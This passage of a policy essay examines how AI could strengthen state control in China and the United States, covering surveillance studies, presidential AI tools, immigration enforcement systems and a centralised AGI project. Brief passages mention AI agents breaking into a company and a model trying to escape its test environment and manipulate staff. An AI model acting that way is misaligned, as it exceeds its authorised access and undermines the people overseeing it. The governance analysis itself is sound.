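- **Party organisations.** The party's rules call for a branch in any workplace with at least three members, and company law requires firms to support its activities. A branch usually has no vote on products, but it gives officials a channel into the company and employees who are under party discipline.
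- **Data and registration rules.** Officials can review a company's cybersecurity and its handling of data. Developers must also register many public-facing models with the internet regulator before launch.
- **Purchases and computing power.** Agencies and state-owned companies are large customers, and the state can decide who gets time on the computers it funds.
- **Travel.** In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

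A company that resisted would have no court comparable to Judge Lin's to protect it. But compulsion also has drawbacks for Beijing. China's AI industry depends on young engineers, competition between firms and contact with researchers abroad. If a ministry took over a leading developer and the best staff left, the company would fall behind.

Recent evidence suggests that Beijing is tightening its hold over computing power more than over ownership. Officials who allocate scarce chips can reward or punish a developer even if the state owns no shares in it. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies is pressing them to invest in AI data centres. The latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, evaluation of models, and a national system to monitor computing power and direct where it goes. A 2025 law reaffirmed support for private business. These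 documents are better evidence of what the leadership intends than of what officials do.

The Cairo Review expects China's government to take harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted official guidance, if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or if American developers crossed a dangerous threshold while China depended on private firms with other priorities. Even then, it expects officials to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and direct instructions. It argues persuasively that China is further from formal nationalisation than many Americans assume, but that its government already has more day-to-day influence over developers than Washington has.

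The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, but the army may use their work more than this finding suggests. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a PLA unit can download a model and run it on its own computers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that army procurement notices had mentioned DeepSeek's models. The developer of a published model cannot withdraw it and may not even know that the army is using it, so a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon could hardly arise.

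### Facial recognition and protest: the "AI-tocracy" study

The strongest evidence on AI and political control in China concerns facial recognition, which matches faces on camera to a database. It is not a frontier system and can't write software, plan an operation or read a general's correspondence. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese police buy more facial recognition after unrest, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that sell it.

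The researchers used a database built on news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also found 28,023 contracts in finance ministry records that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, for a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

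The first comparison followed each prefecture, a city with its surrounding area, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A third factor, such as a wave of factory closures, could have caused both increases, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather data. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and poor visibility affect whether a protest breaks out in a particular city, but police don't buy AI because of the weather. If purchases still rise after unrest that the weather helped to cause, the unrest is probably the reason.

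This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the result depends partly on how the data are randomly divided, and the median across 100 divisions was 0.24. The larger figures therefore probably overstate the effect, though its direction is well supported.

To find out whether the purchases worked, Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. In their simplest estimate,

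effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *S*,

where *S* is the prefecture's stock of police AI in standard deviations above the average. With an average stock, a one-standard-deviation change towards protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it raises unrest by 0.69, or a quarter less. In two of the four versions they ran, this reduction was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually prefer. AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Nor was there a clear effect from AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the cause was policing and not better local government in general.

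Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. These are among the few measurements available for Kulveit and colleagues' argument that automation makes a government less dependent on people who might refuse orders. Two years after its first contract from an area with recent unrest, an AI supplier had produced about 10 more software products (49 per cent) than it otherwise would have. Some of the additional products were for commercial customers.

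The study has several limits. The weather is random, but police choose where to buy AI, so areas with a large stock may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. The figures count only unrest that reached the news, so they would miss a protest that censors hid completely. The main analysis also leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which issued almost 40 per cent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, one of the most heavily watched regions. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

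Officials still need many people for this kind of control. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a study from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. Protests over seized land and unpaid wages continue, and in 2022 people in many cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns despite the cameras. This evidence all concerns citizens in public places. A general could plot against Xi without joining a crowd, so the study offers little guidance on whether AI could find him.

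### Rivalry inside the ruling group

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and appeal to members of Congress. But a Chinese general who objected to how Xi used an AI system would have to seek support from other senior officials, and Xi could treat this as forming a clique, one of the charges against Zhang Youxia. With no outside body to appeal to, members of the ruling group would struggle over which of them runs the AI. Several groups could gain from running it, although this is again inference.

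| Who runs the system | What they could do with it | How Xi could limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline inspectors | Choose whose records to examine | Give a rival agency the same data |
| The commission's General Office | Decide which warnings reach Xi | Take some reports directly from the services |
| The Joint Staff Department | Shape the military options he sees | Have other planners repeat the analysis |
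| A developer's engineers | Change the model without telling him | Have military engineers test each version |

Each of these limits requires giving more people access to the system, and Xi would have to trust them too. He could restrict access and depend heavily on a few operators, or widen it and accept that more officials would know the system's findings. An American president would face the same choice, but inspectors general, congressional committees and courts might also discover an abuse that his own staff had hidden from him.

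The system would probably matter most if Xi, who is 73, fell ill or died. American law names the president's successor, so officers know whose orders to obey. Xi has no named successor as party leader, and the next party congress is not until the second half of 2027. In the meantime, whoever ran the system might know which generals had met which Politburo members and who had taken bribes. That person could use this to bargain for the leadership, or to arrest rivals before they agreed on a candidate.

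Other senior officials therefore have a reason to want control of such a system divided among several agencies while Xi is still in power, though they probably could not insist on it. The military commission would be a natural place to raise this, but its only member besides Xi is the general who investigated its former members.

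## Presidential control of civilian agencies through AI

An American president, like Xi Jinping, commands far more officials than he can watch. Nearly three million people work for the federal government in about 400 agencies, and most of their decisions never reach the White House. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that AI could remove this limit on presidential power. Rozenshtein is a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, he is on leave from his university and works at Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the president.

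Four of the five mechanisms Rozenshtein describes extend what a president can do, and the fifth gives the president control over how the whole executive branch carries it out. Rozenshtein thinks existing tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough, and does not assume superhuman AI.

### Four ways to extend presidential power

A president has extra powers in an emergency. More than 40 declared national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein spoke, but major past crises such as the Civil War and the Depression eventually ended. Rozenshtein expects AI to make the threat continuous, because hostile governments could use it to find and attack weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. In his example, a foreign attack on American infrastructure lasts 48 hours, but the surveillance of network traffic that the president orders in response never stops.

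Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, though Rozenshtein acknowledges exceptions, including the steel case and rulings for terrorism detainees after 2001. An emergency declaration also gives the president only the powers that Congress has written into statutes, though Congress may add more. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Sharma (2026), in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, explains that the act would let the secretary of homeland security shut down certain large private AI models in an emergency. She points out that the government's own automated immigration enforcement has no such switch.

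Rozenshtein calls his second mechanism perfect enforcement. Agencies can pursue only a fraction of offences, so officials choose which ones to pursue. If AI could detect every offence, a president might argue that his constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" allows or even requires him to punish them all. Punishing every offence would make existing laws harsher without a vote in Congress. For example, a law that fines businesses $5,000 for a late form would go from mild to severe if agencies used software to pursue every late form instead of having inspectors pursue one in 500.

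A president could also use AI for mass persuasion. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and Rozenshtein finds no constitutional limit on its volume. He imagines a scandal in 2027, after which a White House system sends fake crime statistics to a worried parent in Ohio, while a law student next door gets messages calling the investigation a partisan witch hunt. As evidence that this is feasible, he cites leaked documents that described a system by the Chinese company GoLaxy that monitors millions of posts a day and writes tailored replies.

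Parts of that example would probably be illegal. In it, officials also persuade social media companies to bury news of congressional hearings, and the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Congress's annual spending laws forbid agencies to pay for propaganda that Congress has not authorised. But neither rule clearly stops a president from sending millions of truthful but one-sided messages.

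The fourth mechanism is secret security operations, where AI's opacity adds to official secrecy (Deeks's "double black box") and its speed leaves no time for review. In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign AI system probes the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m., and an American military system counterattacks within three minutes under authority granted in advance. An officer learns of it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day from CNN. Congress clearly loses power here, but so does the president, who made no decision about this particular attack. Eisenhower accepted a similar loss of control when he authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons without reaching him first.

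### The unitary executive theory

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in "a President". Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that all executive authority belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. Lawyers have mostly argued about whether the president can fire those people. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1926, then limited it in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*.

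The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in June 2026, in a case brought by Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. It held six to three that Congress could not protect the commission's members from removal (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*). The majority reasoned that executive officers are subject to the president's "superintendence" (law firm DLA Piper, 2026). The ruling probably also ends such protection at other commissions that can issue binding rules, decide claims and sue in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

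This version of unitary executive theory concerns who controls the executive branch, not how much power the branch has. *The Unitary Executive* (Redish, 2024) describes a stronger version, under which a president could do whatever she thinks the national interest requires and might claim the power to seize voting machines. Winning every case about firing officials would not necessarily give a president this broader power.

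The right to fire officials is also of limited use to a president who does not know what those officials are doing. Rozenshtein repeats Truman's joke that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen. Officials delay, misread their instructions or never learn what the president wants. Even a hard-working president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues closely and must leave the rest to others.

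AI could change this by substituting for the president's attention. Rozenshtein imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Suppose an official at the Environmental Protection Agency drafts a rule on wetlands permits, a subject the president has never considered. The model predicts from his energy policy that he would want faster permits for pipelines, and the draft goes back to the official for revision. White House staff occasionally check a few of these predictions with the president and correct the model.

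The official's own judgement now counts for less, even though she has not been disloyal and nobody has threatened to fire her. Rozenshtein notes that this fits the Supreme Court's reasoning that only the president and vice-president are elected by the entire nation, though he thinks the reasoning is poor. A prediction about wetlands is also not a decision by the president, and the staff who choose the training examples could slip in their own preferences. They might gain more from such a system than the president does.

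The law offers some protection in this example. Congress often assigns a decision to a specific official and lists what she must consider. If she rejects a permit rule because a model predicted the president would oppose it, and ignores the flooding evidence the statute requires her to weigh, a court can set her decision aside.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, disagrees with Rozenshtein about the direction and expects the larger gain to come from sending information up to the president. His "Presidential Model" would operate in the Oval Office, with separate AI agents for subjects such as defence and finance, or for tasks such as legal analysis. He adds that most federal limits on AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not obey. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches,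 the law on keeping presidential records and any conditions Congress attached to the model's funding would still apply.

The two designs would work best together, because a president who sends his preferences to every agency still has to find out whether officials follow them, and good reports alone would not let him act on thousands of small decisions. DiNapoli also warns that a model inclined to agree with its user could leave the president in an echo chamber.

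### A visa overstay, step by step

In Rozenshtein's most detailed civilian example, the president orders the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each of them. Those people could include a tourist whose permission to stay ended 11 days ago, while he was in hospital.

The system needs each person's travel records and address. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already has a platform called ImmigrationOS, built by the data company Palantir, that ranks people for removal, including those who overstay visas. ICE's data sources include motor vehicle departments, the Social Security Administration, number-plate readers and commercial data brokers, according to Jacobs in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*.

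The strictest legal limit here protects tax records. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The tax code requires an agency requesting this kind of information to supply the taxpayer's address, but the IRS procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, such as a ZIP code, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. A federal judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026).

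Other privacy laws are weaker. The Privacy Act covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not protect the tourist. A later law requires agencies that match government databases to have a written agreement and to give people a chance to correct their data before officials act on it. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found too little public information to tell whether that law covers ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE uses to map potential targets. A 2002 law requires a privacy assessment for new systems that hold personal data. The government never published one for ELITE, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026).

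The system compares the date the tourist should have left with departure records, finds no match and flags him. It would also flag someone who left by an unrecorded route or had applied for an extension. ELITE then gives an address a confidence score from 0 to 100.

Federal policy requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, but each agency classifies its own systems. Homeland Security classifies ELITE as not high-impact, saying that it only cleans up address data and is not the main basis for important decisions. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues contrast this with sworn testimony and press reports that ICE uses it to find "target rich" areas. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) disputes the department's argument that human review lowers the risk. She works for Democracy Forward, whose foundation represents the group suing over the tax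 records.

Rozenshtein thinks the constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection might even favour the system if it made fewer errors than people and treated identical cases identically. An existing tool, ICE's "Hurricane Score", shows how it could fail to meet those conditions. The tool estimated whether someone under supervision would disappear, based partly on how closely ICE already monitored that person. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, explains that closer monitoring raised the score, which could then justify still closer monitoring.

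The system automatically prepares an arrest warrant and sends the tourist's address to an officer's phone. Biometric Update's *Data, quotas, and biometric surveillance are reshaping US immigration enforcement* reports that a deportation official signs the warrant, so no judge examines the data before the arrest. A judge's warrant to enter a home requires evidence about the particular person, and a confidence score alone does not provide it. This may be why ELITE seems suited to sweeps of whole areas, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. After his arrest, the tourist would normally get a hearing before an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, and could later appeal to a federal court.

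Today, officials have discretion over cases like that of the tourist in Rozenshtein's example. An officer who sees the hospital record might leave him alone, a supervisor might put him below someone with a conviction for assault, or a government lawyer might drop the case. In the example, all three carry out the system's instructions instead. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, which allows officials to show mercy but does not require them to.

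Complete enforcement is unlikely, because deporting people also takes detention beds, aircraft and hearings. A president who has a list of everyone he could deport, but can deport only a tenth of them, still has to choose which tenth. If AI ranked the list, the choice would move from thousands of officials to whoever sets the ranking, and that person could use it against critics. The Constitution forbids officials from choosing targets by race or punishing protected speech, but a target would have to prove that they had done so, which is difficult if the ranking is secret.

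The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme already uses AI to search social media for foreigners who seem to support terrorist groups, so that it can cancel their visas. Mackler calls the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist at Columbia University, an early test of the programme, and argues that the programme can also catch lawful speech.

### Systems in use and systems still planned

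Immigration provides the strongest evidence for Rozenshtein's argument. Homeland Security listed more than 200 AI projects in its 2025 inventory, nearly 37 per cent more than the previous July, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One of them, ELITE, uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. Latin Times' *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* reports a senior ICE official's claim that Palantir's technology raised the agency's success in locating targets from about 27 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, but nobody outside the agency appears to have checked that figure.

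The asylum service also runs a text-analysis tool that flags applications for extra scrutiny. Mackler reports that applicants do not learn that software has flagged them, and that officers need special permission to raise its findings in an interview. This requirement limits officers' freedom to test whether the software is right.

But much of this is ordinary database work, and it has not replaced people. ICE hired more than 12,000 employees while ELITE was spreading, and Loftus found that some of them could use the app before passing their background checks. *How tech powers immigration enforcement* (Stewart, Du and Turner Lee, 2025) traces many of the tools to past administrations. Records from May 2024, under President Biden, show that ICE ran about 42 AI tools when the public inventory listed 23.

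The new data may weaken the states. Federal immigration officers have long depended on local police and state records, so a state could obstruct a president by refusing to cooperate. Private suppliers can now provide some of the information a state withholds. Sharma said in a Tech Policy Press podcast, *Why Palantir’s ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*, that these companies have become a third governing power in immigration, between the federal government and the states. The executive is replacing some of its dependence on governors with dependence on Palantir.

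There is much less evidence for the fifth mechanism. Rozenshtein's main real-world example is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify replies to an email inviting federal employees to resign. The team later used AI to judge whether employees' weekly work was "mission critical". An administration could use the same method to search employees' emails for signs of dissent, and federal employees have little constitutional protection for their privacy at work. But sorting replies to a mass email is very different from deciding thousands of policy questions as the president would.

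In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. This was the most ambitious example of AI rule-writing, but it was still only a plan. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel said at a meeting, adding, "We're flooding the zone." The Treasury has reported a tool that can pick out regulations for repeal and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal. Agencies must still publish most proposed rules, answer important public comments and give reasons, and courts can strike down a rule that doesn't meet these requirements.

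Rozenshtein has since accepted that the change is slow. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) write that advanced AI has "yet to fundamentally transform" the executive branch, though they expect it to do so under this president or a later one.

### Resistance from courts, officials and bad data

The tax case shows that courts can stop an agency from sharing data. An appeals court has upheld the order blocking the IRS from sharing data with ICE, according to FedScoop, and a second district court issued an injunction. The same appeals court had earlier ruled for the government in a related case, but that case did not address how the IRS had actually shared the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. The government calls the faulty disclosures an "inadvertent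 misapplication" of a lawful policy, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*.

The first judge did not act until November 2025, seven months after the agreement, when ICE already had the addresses. O'Keefe and colleagues expect this problem to grow. If software can act on a million records overnight, a court order issued a month later may come too late, leaving people to seek compensation instead.

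Officials also resisted, and several left the IRS over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026), but it went ahead. The people who told reporters about ELITE may have had more effect, because lawyers and legislators can now ask about it. An AI agent built to protect government secrets would not disclose such a tool to a journalist. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that the law protects employees who refuse to break it and that a later administration could prosecute those who break it, but neither the protection nor the risk of prosecution gives software a reason to refuse.

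Bad data weakens Rozenshtein's assumption that an agency can find everyone. The IRS could verify only 47,289 of the 1.28 million people ICE asked about, under 4%, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*. The news site Context reports immigration arrests based on inaccurate information. But errors restrain a president only if he or the courts object to them. An agency willing to arrest the wrong people can use an unreliable system widely, and the resulting mistakes may frighten citizens as well as foreigners.

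AI could also help those who check the president. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could use it to draft bills faster, whether legal software could help people defend their rights, and whether engineers could design government AI that automatically reports abuses to committees and obeys court orders. These remain research questions. A committee with good software could search ten million agency emails in a day, but it would first have to obtain them. Only the executive could install a reporting function in its own systems. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the president to gain most by default, because he can direct a single organisation while Congress has 535 members who disagree.

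### Reforms that a president could block

Rozenshtein says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies. He concedes that a president can veto restrictions on presidential power, though some of the reforms don't need the president's signature.

| Proposed reform | Who has to agree | How a president could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress approves powerful AI systems before agencies use them | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | Interpret "powerful" narrowly |
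| Emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed | The same | Declare a new emergency |
| People review important decisions, and the AI's reasons are explainable | The same | Let the review become a formality |
| An independent inspector general for AI | The same | Dismiss the inspector |
| Technical advisers for Congress | Both chambers and the president, usually in a spending bill | Withhold information from them |
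| Technical experts for judges | Judges, who can already appoint them | Claim that the evidence is secret |
| Audits of companies that sell AI to agencies | Congress by statute, or the president through purchasing rules | Exempt classified systems |
| AI designed to follow the law | The developer and the agency that buys it | Have engineers retrain it |
| Constitutional rulings that require openness and human oversight | Judges, in a suitable case | Appoint judges who disagree |

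The president's veto has limited Congress's power to end national emergencies. A 1976 law let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of provision was unconstitutional. When both chambers voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

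An independent inspector general may also now be harder to create, because the president could cite the Slaughter decision against any law protecting the inspector from dismissal. Advisers who work for Congress avoid this problem. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by defunding it but never repealed the law that created it, so a spending bill could revive it.

Mackler proposes reforms that require no new statute. She wants agencies to tell people when AI has affected their case, document how officials review the AI's results, and suspend any system that lacks a published privacy assessment. But the agencies that would carry out these reforms answer to the president, and outsiders can't easily force them to comply. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that EPIC, the civil liberties group, had no right to sue for a privacy assessment of a presidential commission's collection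 of voter data.

Disclosure rules have already proved hard to enforce. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude that Homeland Security and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. States can restrict how their own agencies share data, but a December 2025 executive order threatens lawsuits and the loss of federal money to discourage state rules on AI.

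Congress could also write a limit on presidential power that takes effect on 20 January 2029, when President Trump's term ends. He would give up none of his own power by signing it, and neither party yet knows whether the limit would bind a president of its own.

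## A single government project to build advanced AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. A national project would bring the best engineers, the chips and the model weights into one government-run organisation, and private rivals might have to join it or close. A president's power over the project would depend on who appoints its head, who may use its systems and who can stop it.

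### Plans for a national project

The commission's plan dealt mainly with money and speed. The commission asked Congress to let the executive sign large multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority in military purchasing. Unless Congress added other rules, the president would choose the official in charge, and that official would decide who used the results. Congress could stop the work only by passing a law or refusing to fund it.

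The White House has compared its Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI for scientific research, to the Manhattan Project. Several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to it, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column. But the developers keep their own models and still compete, so Genesis is a shared research programme rather than a single project. The president set it up by executive order and can redirect it the same way. The column urges him to direct it at curing cancer before his term ends.

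Some people on the left want public ownership of AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says the industry is embedding itself in the security state and that he wants to expropriate its owners rather than rescue them. Nationalisation would remove the owners from that relationship, but it might leave the security agencies running the systems themselves unless Congress gave the job to someone else.

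*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats nationalisation as very unlikely because of its cost, the legal challenges and the state's lack of capacity. It proposes a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership. Allies would share the costs and expect a say in decisions, so a president might have to answer to their ministers. The allies would have less leverage if all the computers were in the United States.

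### What the Defense Production Act can compel

A president could try to start the project without waiting for a new law by using the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president make a company accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. He can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian buyers.

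These powers might create a monopoly without nationalising any company. If three private developers were each waiting for 200,000 chips, and the project placed a priority order for 600,000 with the same manufacturer, the manufacturer would have to fill the project's order first. The developers could still legally train new models but would have no new chips to train them on. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says that a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

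Forcing a developer to change its model would be harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the act mainly puts government orders first and does not direct how a company works. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without its safety training is a new product, and that its usage restrictions are among its usual terms. Officials could reply that they want the same model with fewer conditions.

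*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written the day after Hegseth threatened to use the act, concludes that what the act allows depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". Jones Walker describes the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture, and as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said Congress had not passed the act to help officials "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Her statement does not bind a judge, but Congress could let most of the act's powers lapse. They expire unless Congress renews them every few years, and a president cannot veto a lapse.

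When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but he had not followed the act's procedures, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked authority for the seizure. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, so a president could not rely on it to take a developer's model weights. Other wartime statutes let officials take over some plants whose owners refuse military orders, but no court has decided whether a data centre counts as such a plant.

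An order for ordinary access to a model ahead of other customers would probably fall into Jackson's highest category, but an order that gave the project most of the country's AI chips would be more doubtful. The Supreme Court has held that the executive needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political importance, and Congress wrote the act's allocation clause decades before anyone trained a frontier AI system.

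### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised government AGI project less dangerous if it happens, but takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with an unstated number of experts in AI safety and governance, and on nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing. They therefore rest on expert judgement and analogy, and nobody has tried them together.

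| Feature | What it does | Does it restrain political leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| Information channels | Engineers report dangerous capabilities and can dissent safely | A little, if the law protects people who expose a danger |
| Pauses | Any engineer can briefly halt a training run | Yes, during training |
| Board | Technical experts approve large training runs and new internal uses | Yes, on safety but not on strategy |
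| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | Partly, if an inspector reports to Congress |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rival countries and plan for crises | Hardly; it mostly informs them |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check treaties that limit AI | Only once leaders have signed a treaty |
| Automated research plan | The project limits what AI may do in its own development | Hardly; it mainly restrains the AI |

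The board is the strongest of these. Congress would create it by statute, and its members would be civilians with technical expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing them the way the government chooses the heads of its nuclear safety bodies. The president would nominate up to five people, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would vote before training began, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to more data or systems. Each step would need a supermajority. If that meant four votes out of five, two members could stop a training run that the president wanted.

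The president might then dismiss the board's members. The Supreme Court's decision in the Slaughter case probably lets a president do this even if the board has binding power over an executive project and the statute forbids removal. But the Senate would have to confirm any replacements. If the law required four votes to approve training, dismissing two of the board's five members would leave too few to approve it. If the law let the project continue whenever the board lacked enough members, the president could use dismissals to avoid needing its approval. The rule for what happens when the board lacks enough members could therefore matter more than the members' qualifications.

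Unlike most federal employees, engineers could trigger an immediate halt to their project's work. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this power to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. An engineer who saw a model trying to escape its test environment would contact a designated colleague, who would halt training at once. That colleague would avoid the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the pause in writing within the hour, and the board would make the final decision on resuming. The president could also order a halt on his own. These powers to stop training would not prevent someone from misusing a finished model.

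Urgent warnings would go to the board, chosen executive officials and the two internal monitoring teams through a system like the one that carries intelligence alerts to the White House. That system cut the delay from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. Congress would not receive the warnings and would depend on the inspector's reports, which could arrive months later.

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her study, though she urges others to take it seriously. The crisis planners she proposes would prepare for a group inside the project trying to seize power, and might respond by shutting systems down or calling in the military. These plans would help a president against disloyal staff, but would be of little use if the president led the attempt, because he commands the military.

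### One project or several?

A single project would have advantages. Private companies may be unable to protect a frontier system's weights from a determined foreign state without the government's help. The project could also pause without an American competitor overtaking it. And it could be more accountable than a private company, because it would need money from Congress and inspectors would have a legal right to its records.

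Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, examines these claims. It agrees that a single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies. But teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems and expose faults.

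The effect on competition with China is less clear. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. It might also prompt China to centralise and speed up its own AI development, and a project that politicians had promoted as a way to beat China would be hard to pause. A single organisation has fewer separate systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is a more valuable target and would attract more serious attacks. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

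Forethought considers it very unclear whether centralising AI development in one government project would be good overall, but its best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. Fewer people outside the project would have the skill to notice misconduct. Other people would also get less access to advanced AI, because nobody would be competing to sell it to them. The project would be closer to the president, who can pay more attention to one organisation than to five. Congress could require the project to let companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it to lobby or invest in the media, but Forethought questions what would make the project obey these rules once it was powerful.

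Competition between suppliers may be a weaker check on the president than it seems, since the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms. Having several suppliers makes it harder for a president to keep the best AI to himself, but easier for him to find one that will do as he asks. In a single project, he would have no other supplier to turn to if the board or the engineers refused.

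Accountability also depends on openness, and the original Manhattan Project is a poor model for that. Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice-president, learned of the project only after Roosevelt died.

### The Manhattan Trap

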